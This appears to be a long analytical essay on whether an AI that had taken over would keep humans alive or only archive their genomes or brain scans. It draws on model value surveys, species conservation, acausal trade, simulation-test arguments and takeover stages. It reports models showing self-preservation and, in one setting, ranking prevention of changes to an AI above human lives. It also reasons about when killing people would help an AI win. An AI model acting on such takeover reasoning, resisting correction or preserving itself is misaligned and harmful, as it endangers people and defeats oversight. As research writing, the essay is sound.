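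In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, Arctotherium (2025), a blogger with strong political views, repeated part of the experiment on newer models without letting them reason. Almost all the models valued lives above money. Their rankings of nationalities varied widely, and some ratios changed greatly when the question was about years of healthy life instead of rescue from illness.

The task a model is doing also affects its choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Rankings within the categories of human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. In school essays,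 Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other settings.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether making an option better also made models choose it more often. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4 kept the right order in 41 percent of cases with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it did so in 59 percent, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 74 percent. The test is strict, since one small dip in how often a model chooses a better version counts as a failure, but the results cast doubt on the idea that coherent values simply emerge as models get larger.

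Models look friendlier on questionnaires. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) found that they tend to favour benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare over power and achievement, although a prompt can change this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people and found the models tightly clustered at the edge of the human range. If future AIs are this similar, humanity's fate may depend on one set of values rather than an average over many.

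Models' stated values are also an uncertain guide to their behavior. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models agreed closely about values but did not reliably act on their understanding of them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. In *SurvAIval* (2026), simulated users gave 15 AI agents decisions that affected the agents' own operation. The agents showed self-preservation in 26 percent of episodes, and in 70 percent of those the user did not get the outcome they wanted.

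These results make it less likely that an AI trained on human writing would be wholly indifferent to people. They also suggest that it might care more about lives and welfare than about DNA, which would favour keeping living people. But none of them compares living people with an archive, and none can detect caring as weak as one part in a trillion. The surveys also don't measure how much a model would give up for humans, because a model loses nothing by choosing option A. If they did, the instability would hardly matter, because a shift of 2.47 times is less than half a power of ten, while the illustrative estimates of the resources needed for people and for an archive differ by eleven powers of ten.

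A superintelligence might also have had very different training, and it could reflect on its values for far longer than any model in these experiments. The question concerns an AI that has already taken over, so if it had earlier scored as benevolent and averse to force, either its answers were misleading or its values had changed since the test.

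## What do humans do with species they care about only a little?

Surveys of language models can't show how a mind with effectively all power would treat creatures it cared about slightly. Humans have nearly that much power over other animals, and both sides of the debate cite how they have used it. Christiano points out that people pay to preserve the environment, while Soares points to what happened to horses after the car.

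### Cows and horses

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts in large part because nobody can yet turn the parts into something more useful than a cow. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and he thinks cattle numbers might drop sharply once they succeed. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle. Farmers had less use for their wild ancestor, the aurochs, and took over its land while hunters shot the survivors. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627. Cattle show what happens to useful animals, but a superintelligence would probably have little use for people.

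Horses are a better test because they lost most of their usefulness within a few decades. The United States had 25 million horses and other equines in 1920 and 3 million by 1960, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* reports 6.65 million for 2023, though part of the rise may come from a different way of counting, since the government's farm census leaves out riding stables and the Council surveys households. The country has gone from one horse for every four people in 1920 to about one for every fifty now.

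Soares accepts that the remaining horses exist because some humans like having them around. The American Horse Council Foundation likewise credits the horse industry's survival largely to "how horses tug at the human heart". It adds that no other livestock has made the same move from work to leisure. Donkeys and mules declined, while breeders registered 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s.

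In Maryland, 1.23 percent of households own a horse, and another 29 percent ride or watch horse events. A small minority can therefore keep a large population alive, provided its members control their own money and land. This is budget-share caring, spread over many people. If everyone in Maryland had to agree on one best use for all the state's pasture, they might well not choose horses. The number of horses also depends on fashion. Owners of eleven American breeds registered 277,160 animals in 2001 and 104,942 in 2019, and registrations in 2022 were still 55 percent below the 2001 level.

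The number of horses fell by 22 million over four decades. Owners sent many to slaughter, but a horse lives for about 25 years, so most of the decline could have come from breeding fewer foals. An AI could reduce the human population the same way, by limiting births and letting people live out their lives.

### Keeping species in habitats and in storage

In-situ conservation means protecting ecosystems and viable populations of species in their natural surroundings. Ex-situ conservation takes place outside the natural habitat, in zoos, botanic gardens, seed banks and freezers. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty adopted in 1992, defines both terms (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). In the AI question, a zoo corresponds to a small breeding population in a shelter and a freezer to a genetic archive, but the treaty counts both as ex-situ conservation.

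The Convention on Biological Diversity gives conservation in natural habitats (in-situ) priority over conservation elsewhere (ex-situ), such as in zoos and seed banks. In its preamble, governments describe in-situ conservation as the "fundamental requirement" and add that ex-situ measures "also have an important role to play". Under Article 9, they must take ex-situ measures "predominantly for the purpose of complementing in-situ measures", help threatened species return to their habitats, and avoid endangering wild populations when collecting from them. These duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate", so a government can let a species die out without clearly breaking the treaty.

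The largest store of living animal cells is the Frozen Zoo, which the pathologist Kurt Benirschke founded in San Diego in 1975. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance runs it and keeps cell lines in liquid nitrogen from over 11,500 individuals of 1,337 species, almost twice as many animals as live in the Alliance's two parks. The Alliance describes such storage as "genetic insurance" on its page *Frozen Zoo 50th Anniversary*. In August 2026 the Alliance and Species360, which runs a worldwide database of zoo animals, announced that they would link the frozen samples to the animals' health and care records.

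On average, the Frozen Zoo holds about nine animals of each species. Nine unrelated animals carry 18 copies of most chromosomes, and geneticists would expect them to preserve 1 − 1/18, or 94 percent, of the species' genetic variety by the usual measure, which is the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. Rare variants do much worse. The chance of missing one that appears in one chromosome in a hundred is

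(1 − 0.01)¹⁸ ≈ 83 percent

so a typical sample from the Frozen Zoo is a far thinner archive than 10,000 human genomes would be.

Plants are easier to store. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, held 1,401,285 seed samples after a deposit in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Earlier that year, the vault listed 6,536 species and 132 depositors. The permafrost would keep the seeds frozen even without power. The seeds come from genebanks that keep the originals available to breeders and have already backed them up elsewhere, according to the Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. The vault therefore holds at least a third copy, mainly of crops people still grow.

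### What revival from storage has achieved

Stored seeds have worked as a backup in practice. During the Syrian civil war, a genebank lost access to its seed collection near Aleppo. Starting in 2015, it withdrew its duplicates from the Svalbard vault, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seed to the vault.

Among animals, the black-footed ferret is one of the best results so far. Biologists thought this North American species was extinct until a small population turned up in Wyoming in 1981, and every ferret in the later breeding programme descended from seven animals. A female called Willa died in 1988 without leaving descendants in the programme, but the Frozen Zoo kept her cells. A cloning team used them to produce Elizabeth Ann in December 2020 and two more clones, Antonia and Noreen, in 2023. Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later* reports that Antonia had two offspring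 in 2024, and that the clones and their descendants produced four litters in 2025, with six females and six males in total. Fifteen ferrets in the breeding population now carry Willa's genes, which makes her its eighth founder.

The project needed living animals at every stage. Domestic ferrets carried the clones and supplied the eggs, so the clones have domestic ferret mitochondria. Antonia needed a male black-footed ferret to breed with. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* (2025) describes cloning as an aid to habitat work and reintroduction, not a replacement for them. More than 300 black-footed ferrets live in the wild, almost all because of ordinary captive breeding and release.

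The northern white rhino is much closer to depending on storage alone. Only two are left, both female, and neither can carry a calf. Scientists in the BioRescue project collect eggs from one of them, fertilise the eggs with frozen sperm from dead males, and transfer the embryos to southern white rhinos, a closely related subspecies. By April 2026 they had made 39 embryos, according to Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026). Three transfers in the second half of 2025 did not produce a lasting pregnancy.

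The team had earlier shown that embryo transfer could produce a rhino pregnancy. In September 2023 it transferred a southern white rhino embryo, which grew into a male fetus 6.4 centimetres long (Leibniz-IZW, *World’s first successful embryo transfer in rhinos*). The surrogate mother died of a bacterial infection after about 70 days. By April 2026 the project had carried out only six transfers, which is too few to judge the method. Even if each transfer had a one-in-four chance of producing a calf, there would be about an 18 percent chance that all six would fail. The team points out that human IVF took more than 100 attempts.

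Reviving a species after its last member has died is even harder. In 2003 researchers in Spain cloned a Pyrenean ibex from the frozen skin of the last one, which had died three years earlier. The kid had deformed lungs and lived only a few minutes. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026) reports that Colossal Biosciences announced two more wolf pups on 1 December 2026, bringing its pack to five. The pups have thick white fur like the extinct dire wolf's, but they are grey wolves that Colossal genetically edited to resemble it.

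Those pups illustrate a worry that Soares raised in reply to Christiano. People who set out to preserve nature might also change it deeply, to end wild animals' suffering or to suit their own taste. Soares suspects that an AI preserving humanity this way would end up with a facsimile of it.

### Species that exist only in an archive

The smallpox virus is the clearest case of humans keeping an archive but no living population. It killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, three years after the last known natural case, but the virus remains in two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, governments decided in 1996 to destroy the stocks in June 1999, then postponed this so that scientists could keep developing vaccines, drugs and tests. According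 to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research*, governments again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plan to review that decision by 2029.

Governments went further with rinderpest, a cattle plague declared eradicated in 2011. The Pirbright Institute in England held an archive of the virus, and its scientists recorded the genome of every sample before destroying the stocks. *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019) reports that there were more than 3,000 samples and that the last were burned on 14 June 2019. The institute explains that this keeps the biological information while removing the risk from live virus. An AI that kept human genomes only as data would be doing almost exactly the same thing.

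In both cases, people kept a record of something they considered dangerous because it might be useful. An AI could reason the same way if it feared that people would build a rival superintelligence and also wanted to know how human bodies worked. But smallpox could persist in nature only by infecting hosts, whereas people in a guarded shelter could live without harming the AI.

An animal can also end up existing only as stored cells because its rescuers were too late. The last known po'ouli, a small Hawaiian bird, died in captivity in 2004, before biologists could find it a mate. Its cells went to the Frozen Zoo. Nobody had chosen to keep the cells instead of the bird. By the end of 2025, no one had cloned a bird from stored body cells.

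### What people spend

Keeping horses costs far more than building a seed vault. Maryland owners' average annual spending per horse ranged from $3,148 for some recreational horses to $40,456 for some racing Thoroughbreds. At the lowest figure, keeping all 6.65 million American horses would cost about $21 billion a year. Norway built the Svalbard seed vault for about $9 million, so one year's spending on horses would pay for more than 2,000 such vaults.

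Spending on wildlife is a better measure of concern for a species than spending on horses, whose owners get riding and company in return. American federal and state agencies spend more than $1 billion a year on threatened and endangered species, about half of it on salmon and steelhead trout. The total is roughly one part in 30,000 of the country's output, which is more than 30,000 times the billionth that Greenblatt's argument requires. It is also more than a hundred times what the vault cost to build.

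Species still die out despite this spending, partly because saving them can take a large share of what people have. About a sixth of the world's land now has some form of protection, and farmers, loggers and builders want much of it. An AI would have to give up far less than a sixth of its resources for humanity. Extinctions that happened because habitat took up too much of what people had are therefore weak evidence about an AI that could provide habitat with a small share of its resources.

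### How far the comparison holds

People who care enough about a species to store its cells usually try to keep living animals too, which counts against the idea that slight concern tends to stop at an archive. But the people who run frozen zoos care about animals far more than slightly, and where concern is slight, humans tend to keep nothing. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within about 27 years of its discovery in 1741. The golden toad of Costa Rica disappeared in 1989, 14 years after the Frozen Zoo was founded, and apparently nobody had frozen any of its cells. The Frozen Zoo now has cells from 1,337 species, less than two percent of the vertebrates that biologists have named.

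If people simply weighed value against cost, they would have frozen cells from many species that they didn't save. They have done this for few species, probably because somebody first has to find a rare animal, take a sample and pay a laboratory to grow the cells, and most species never get that attention. A superintelligence could attend to millions of small tasks at once, so it might archive far more thoroughly than humans do. This makes the human record a poor guide to how often caring a little would lead to an archive.

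Humans also protect nature partly for their own sake. The preamble to the 1992 treaty mentions food and health as well as the intrinsic value of living things, and people depend on insects to pollinate crops, forests to hold soil and water, and the sea for fish. An AI that ran on solar power would need none of this, so the conservation that humans do out of self-interest is no reason to expect similar treatment from it.

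Animals also can't state their wishes. A rhino can run from a vet, but it can't say whether it would want its species preserved only as frozen genetic material. People could tell an AI directly, like the weaker species in Christiano's example. The AI then couldn't claim not to know what they wanted, though it might still ignore them, as conquerors have often ignored people who plainly asked to be left alone.

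Finally, humans have a practical reason to keep species alive because they can't yet revive them reliably. An AI that had mastered revival wouldn't have that reason. It is hard to know how much people would still prefer living animals if they could revive species too. Ol Pejeta Conservancy describes a survey in the Czech Republic, Germany and Italy in which people broadly supported assisted reproduction for wildlife when conservationists used it alongside habitat protection and zoos. That suggests they want living rhinos and not just the means to make them, but nobody has yet been able to offer them a reliable way to bring a species back from storage.

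## Would trade or uncertainty about other powers favour living people or an archive?

An AI that cares too little about people to delay its expansion for them might still delay it if someone else offered it enough of what it mainly wants. Writers on this subject usually use paperclips as their example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. Such a trade avoids the problem with marginal caring, because even an AI that puts every galaxy to its best use would spare people if it gained more paperclips than it lost by doing so.

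In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that about 60 percent of his case for AIs having a slight motive to save people comes from trade, and 40 percent from the AIs' own kindness. The trading partners could be aliens the AI meets, agents it will never meet, or beings running it in a simulation. He accepts that nearly all of them may have better uses for their resources, but thinks a tiny fraction could offer enough in exchange for saving people.

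### Aliens who buy a copy of Earth

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after a takeover. The AI keeps records of the people it killed and sends probes to every star it can reach. Far away, it meets aliens who are protected by their own superintelligence. Some of these aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes.

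Soares allows that kind aliens might give these people a small part of their territory to live in. He would call that charity, since humans would have made no bargain with the AI. He also doubts that this is likely, and points out that buyers might alter people's minds before running them, or run many copies billions of years later.

The AI would probably wait a long time before meeting aliens it could trade with. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which is mainly about simulations, puts the nearest expanding aliens at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would probably have reached Earth already. If both sides set out at the same time towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years.

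A glass disc might last that long unchanged, but a living population would go through about two million generations and could become a different species unless the AI prevented people from ageing or evolving. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, made a similar point to Greenblatt, that some buyers who cared about humanity might prefer a pristine copy to a stunted population that had evolved for millions of years in poor conditions.

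Neighbours would also change what the AI loses by waiting. Suppose aliens hemmed it in at 50 million light years on every side. A year's delay would move that border about half a light year inwards, and the AI would lose

3 × 0.5 / (5 × 10⁷) = 3 × 10⁻⁸

of its region. That is about 150 times the share it would lose in an empty universe by Ord's figures. A month would take 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is above Greenblatt's ceiling of one billionth. But the whole region would contain only about 550 galaxies, so the month would lose the AI roughly 140,000 stars instead of 25 billion. An AI that counts stars would find it much easier to spare people in a crowded universe, while an AI that counts shares would find it harder.

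Studying humans might also help an AI predict what aliens are like. A participant in an older discussion thought human history would be valuable evidence. Another asked why an AI wouldn't learn more by designing new life forms and experimenting on them. In either case, a good archive would supply most of what the AI wanted.

### Deals with agents the AI will never meet

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose that humans somewhere else built an AI that shared their goals. They might live in a region so distant that no signal from it will ever reach us, or in another branch of history, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Those humans would like people here to survive, and the AI here would like more paperclips to exist anywhere.

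Each side studies a model of the other. The distant humans make paperclips only if they predict that the AI spares people, and the AI spares people only if it predicts that the humans will make paperclips on that condition. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* makes this offer directly to an AI and asks it to treat people well by their own standards.

Soares warns that such agents are not friendly by nature. A paperclip maximiser cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips. If the distant humans would make the paperclips no matter what the AI did, it would kill people here and still benefit from the paperclips.

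Such a deal also requires the AI to reason acausally and to value paperclips it will never see. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who follow acausal decision theories don't necessarily gain more resources than others. An AI could therefore be capable enough to take over without accepting one of these deals.

Soares has sketched how much a deal of this kind might provide. Suppose civilisations agree to insure one another, and each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on those that died. If one in a thousand survives, and distance, transaction costs and rival offers reduce the payment by another factor of a thousand, then each dead civilisation receives

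10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

of a universe. By Ord's figures, that would cover a delay of less than two days. It might pay an AI to move a small group into a shelter, but covering a month for everyone would take about 17 times as much.

He thinks the actual offer could be far smaller, because humanity's success or failure may already be largely settled. If success from here would take 75 lucky coin tosses, the branches where humans win have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. The AI can reach roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars, so even if the winners gave up everything, their offer would be worth about a twentieth of a star. That would compensate the AI for about six millionths of a second of delay. It would cover copying genome databases only if the copying barely interrupted the AI's work.

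Matolcsi replies that the offer could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours to make it, including human histories that diverged 200 years ago, and not only from branches that split off today. This makes the odds much better, though the civilisations making the offer would then be rescuing people less closely related to them.

Soares also asks why survivors would trade paperclips for human lives in another universe when they could create happy people at home. The answer depends on whether they care about the particular people in danger. Survivors who want as many happy lives as possible should create them at home, but those who want to save existing children from being killed have a reason to trade.

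Acausal trading partners would have little reason to trade for an archive. They could never collect a disc of genomes or run a brain scan, so they would benefit only if they valued the archive's mere existence. Living people or running emulations would give them the outcome they wanted from the trade.

### A test the AI might be taking

The AI might also behave well because it suspects that someone is watching. Matolcsi traces this argument to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and it later appeared in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". In Matolcsi's version, humans who have solved alignment and settled much of the universe run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. Whenever a simulated AI takes over, they watch what it does.

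To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people free on Earth, and change its own code so that it will not harm them for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that fails can expect at most a computer to run on.

A real AI that had just taken over could not tell whether it was taking this test. If p is its chance of being in the simulation and sparing people would otherwise lose it one planet, it should spare them if

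10p > 1 − p

which is true when p is above one in eleven.

Delay makes such a trade harder. A patient AI would lose about 25 billion stars if it were delayed by a month. Even if every star had one planet, ten planets would compensate it for only a thousandth of a second of delay. Matolcsi recognises the problem and proposes giving each AI more than it expects to lose. He thinks enough people would contribute that humanity could offer somewhat less than one part in ten million of its resources.

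Suppose humanity offered the full 10⁻⁷, and that a fraction s of civilisations like ours solve alignment. The AI should accept a month's delay if

s × 10⁻⁷ > (1 − s) × 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

which is true if more than about one civilisation in 6,000 succeeds. The number of simulations doesn't matter here, because running more of them makes the AI likelier to be in one but divides the same payment among more AIs. The calculation does assume that the AI cannot tell the simulations from reality and values paperclips outside them.

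Soares disputes the first assumption. Simulators have to guess which AIs get built, and most of their guesses will be wrong because there are so many possibilities. If they spread their simulations over a trillion kinds of AI and only one kind really exists, only one simulation in a trillion contains that kind. An AI that knew it was of the real kind could be almost certain that it was not in a simulation. Matolcsi answers that a young AI wouldn't know which kinds were real any better than the superintelligent simulators. That seems right while the AI is young, but the argument would weaken as it learned more, so he wants it to bind itself early.

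The AI also has to believe that somebody will carry out the scheme. Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, objected that nobody today can commit their far more powerful successors to anything. So the AI would have to predict what those successors would choose. Matolcsi also concedes that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it had never seen.

An AI that took seriously the idea that it was being tested in a simulation might find it hard to dismiss later. *Message to Any Future AI*, a paper by Alexey Turchin, suggests that the AI could suspect that it was in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, all testing whether it was benevolent. Even if it escaped one level, it could still be inside another.

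Matolcsi has published what he would pay, which makes him unusually clear about what at least one buyer wants.

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alive and free on Earth | 10 planets, less a deduction for anyone it kills |
| Also improves Earth in ways its inhabitants don't really oppose | Up to 10 more |
| Kills many people but leaves some population alive and free | At least 2 |
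| Kills everyone's body but runs their emulations | At most 2, if the emulations are conscious |
| Keeps only brain scans or genomes | No payment offered |

The man who proposed these prices says he made them up, but he thinks real simulators would have similar principles. The LessWrong writer who argued earlier that brain scanning would take a young AI a lot of resources thinks people who plan such simulations should announce that an AI fails the test if it merely freezes everyone.

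### The 2 percent estimate

The same writer estimated how much risk an AI could remove by preserving people. He thinks any young AI should give at least a 10 percent chance to being in a simulation, and he puts the chance of meeting aliens at about 10 percent as well. In each case, he gives a 10 percent chance that preserving humans makes a difference to the AI's survival:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02

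The sum is right, though if the two risks are independent, the exact figure is 1.99 percent, because both could occur. All four inputs are guesses. The last two are the weakest, because he gives no evidence for how often aliens or simulators would destroy an AI over its treatment of humans.

A critic replied that the risk may be too small to justify the resources. Even if it were large enough, an AI might not know this when it had to decide whether to kill people.

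Even a very small risk could matter to a patient AI. Waiting a month would lose it 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything, and a 2 percent chance of losing everything is more than a billion times as bad. If the AI accepted the two 10 percent figures, it should wait as long as the chance that sparing people mattered was above about one in 12 billion.

The stronger objection is that the estimate includes only powers that would punish the AI for killing people. Arnold compares the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God because the possible reward is infinite. The usual reply is that there may be many gods who want different things. Some aliens or simulators might want humans dead, and others might reward an AI for expanding as fast as possible. The AI would have to weigh these possibilities against the chance of being punished for killing people, and if the chances were nearly equal,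 it would have little reason to do anything for people.

Other powers' reasons to want humans alive and their reasons to want humans dead probably aren't equally strong. Beings who evolved and had to face the danger of building AI themselves have an obvious reason to dislike an AI that killed its makers. It is much harder to see why anyone would reward an AI for killing a powerless species, though Greenblatt mentions one possible reason. Someone might threaten humans to extort those who care about them, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

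An archive might also remove part of the risk. Suppose a brain-state archive satisfied these powers in nine cases out of ten. Keeping people alive would then reduce the risk by only another 0.2 percentage points, but that is still about 100 million times what the AI would lose by waiting a month. An AI that believed anything close to the 2 percent estimate should therefore keep people alive, unless it was impatient or sparing them was dangerous in some other way.

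### What would a buyer want?

Arnold thinks trade would favour storage. He argues that an AI that has just taken over doesn't know who the buyers are or how much they will pay, so it should keep whatever it can sell to the widest range of them. A brain-state archive would suit many buyers because the AI could later run the scans or use them to rebuild the solar system as it was. He thinks the AI would lose only buyers who strongly prefer an uninterrupted original to a faithful reconstruction, a preference he finds strangely specific.

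He also thinks the AI could get a higher price if it had scans to offer. Living people alone would attract only altruists who wanted exactly that, but scans would also attract what he calls "Weird Curious Zookeepers", who would bid against the altruists. Even the kinder aliens might think of humans the way someone thinks of a tree, wishing it well without believing that it has opinions about its future.

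Greenblatt answered that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that the humans considered about as bad as killing them. A buyer who cares about people would presumably care that most of them don't want to be scanned and put into storage. He put the chance that trade would lead AIs to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive at about 75 percent, assuming that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody outbids the buyers who want people kept alive. The estimate therefore leaves out two of the main reasons trade might fail.

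Arnold suspected that Greenblatt's arguments for the AI's kindness and for the buyers' kindness relied on the same assumption. Greenblatt agreed that the two were connected, and said he would become less hopeful about both if humans turned out, after reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans. Arnold thinks trade is unlikely to let people simply survive, and says he would put the chance below one percent if he had no doubts about his own reasoning.

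Arnold's argument is convincing for buyers who can come and collect, but the AI doesn't have to choose between living people and an archive. If it can scan brains without destroying them, which a superintelligence probably could, it can keep everyone alive and sell copies to any zookeeper who arrives. Recording genomes is even easier, since it takes only a little saliva. By keeping people alive and recording them, the AI could serve both groups of bidders and still switch to storage alone later.

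The wider market for archives therefore gives the AI a reason to make one without giving it a reason to kill anybody. Trade favours keeping people alive as well if the AI would earn enough extra by doing so. For a patient AI with no close neighbours, the extra payment would have to be worth more than about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could reach. Aliens who arrive after 50 million years may pay nothing extra for people who lived and died in the meantime. Simulators and distant survivors are more likely to pay extra, because they would be paying for how the AI treats people now.

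This exchange was about brain scans. A genetic archive is much less useful to a buyer, because although a zookeeper could grow new humans from it, an altruist could not use it to rescue anyone who was alive at takeover.

Genomes would also be hard to sell in large numbers, since a few thousand cover nearly all human genetic variety and a superintelligence could invent convincing genomes for people who never lived. Biologically curious aliens might still want a few thousand real ones. The AI could store those so easily that even a slim chance of a sale would justify keeping them, but that chance would give it no reason to keep anyone alive.

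### People as a backup for the AI's machinery

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI might keep some humans alive as caretakers. A severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a fault that spread through all its systems could disable its computers and robots together. Human bodies would survive some of these disasters, and people are good at improvising repairs.

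Neither kind of archive would help in such an emergency, because the AI would need working machines to revive anyone.

The AI would want only a small population, which would be easier to feed and watch. It would also have a reason to keep its caretakers content, since unhappy ones might leave it broken. In A. Nobody's scenario, people live comfortably, have never known any other society, and depend on the AI for everything. The writer expects limits on having children to cause the most trouble, because people have often resisted them.

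A patient AI would need only a small benefit to justify keeping living people. Moving ten thousand of them into a shelter might delay it by a day, which would lose it about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of what it could reach. Keeping them as caretakers would be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of a permanent breakdown by more than that.

But human caretakers could also increase the danger. The writer A. Nobody admits that an AI could almost certainly design better backups itself, and that it might not accept even a slight risk of rebellion. It could bury switched-off repair robots deep underground, shielded from any pulse and built differently from its other machines. Those robots would not need air or food, whereas people in a sealed shelter might die soon after the AI's power failed. The caretakers would also have to understand technology far beyond anything humans have built, and they might prefer not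 to repair the AI.

Any need for the caretakers would probably be brief. Once the AI had working copies of itself around several stars, no solar flare could disable every copy, and the caretakers would again depend on how much the AI cared about them.

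## Could conflict and haste leave only an archive, and how likely is that?

An AI that controlled many stars could feed eight billion people with a negligible share of its power. But people would first have to survive the early period, when the AI has the fewest resources to spare and is most vulnerable to them.

### How the stakes change as the AI grows

The LessWrong writer who gave the 2 percent estimate divides the AI's growth into stages and considers how useful killing people would be in each. He thinks it could be very useful during the takeover, and still useful while the AI builds solar collectors around the Sun, because the AI could use the Earth's atoms. Once the collectors are complete, he estimates that killing people would gain the AI about 10⁻¹² of its resources. For an AI on a galactic scale, he estimates something like 10⁻³⁵.

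The table shows the share of the AI's power that eight billion human bodies would use at each stage. It counts a galaxy as 100 billion stars like the Sun.

| Stage | Power the AI controls | Share that human bodies would use | Main reason to kill people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | About 12 terawatts | 7 percent | They might fight back |
| Sun surrounded by collectors | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Their planet needs sunlight and cool air |
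| One galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | Almost none |
| Affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | Almost none |

His last figure therefore applies better to an AI that has settled everything within reach than to one with a single galaxy, but the direction is right.

A critic objected that the AI should care about absolute amounts, and that a galactic AI could do far more with a given piece of matter than a younger one. The writer answered that one more piece of matter was unlikely to change a galactic AI's fate. Even in absolute terms, the AI gives up more in the early stages. A month's pause at the start loses a patient AI about 25 billion stars, while feeding everyone afterwards uses a tiny part of one star's light.

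### People as a threat

During a takeover, sparing people could also make the AI's defeat more likely. If it raised the chance of defeat by one in a million, the expected loss would be a millionth of everything the AI hoped to gain, the same as from waiting 5,000 years. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not accept that risk. Greenblatt agrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a very small motive to spare people probably wouldn't prevent deaths of this kind, though a large one could.

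How dangerous people are to an AI depends on how strong it is. Christiano wrote under *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, or that it might carry out threats to make people back down. For a very powerful AI, he considers the danger from people negligible. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion.

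Mass killing may not help even a weak AI. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill few people, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the leaders' best strategy. Commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and trade with, whereas an AI might not. That weakens the comparison, but Greenblatt also argues that an AI may need human allies for a while, and that an early massacre could provoke a stronger response than quietly gaining influence would. He notes that by the time the AI in AI 2027 kills people, it is already so secure that the killing hardly affects its chances of success.

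He is less optimistic if there are many rogue AIs. They would be in different situations, so it is more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, and even a failed attempt to seize power could kill a great many people.

Levin expects that either few people would die or almost everyone would. He doubts that billions would die passively as industry spread, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately. They would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive lead or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that societies can limit the damage from an attack while their hospitals, armies and power grids still work, but deaths may rise suddenly once those fail. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

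The comparison with airliners leaves out the AI's wishes. Wanting survivors can't stop a crash halfway, but an AI with a slight interest in humanity might stop killing once the remaining people were harmless. Levin's argument is more convincing about resistance, where it suggests that an AI couldn't ignore people while it built and would have to disarm them, move them or kill them.

### Rivals racing for resources

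Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all of them paused for a few days, they would together lose almost nothing, but an AI that paused alone could fall behind and end up with a much smaller share.

Suppose two equally strong AIs will divide the universe in proportion to the size of their industries, and one pauses for a month to move people into shelters. If industry doubles every year, the AI that pauses loses about 3 percent of what it would have had. If industry doubles every month, it loses a third. That is roughly 20 billion times the share that a patient AI without rivals would lose from the same pause. If the larger AI could then destroy the smaller one, the AI that paused might lose everything.

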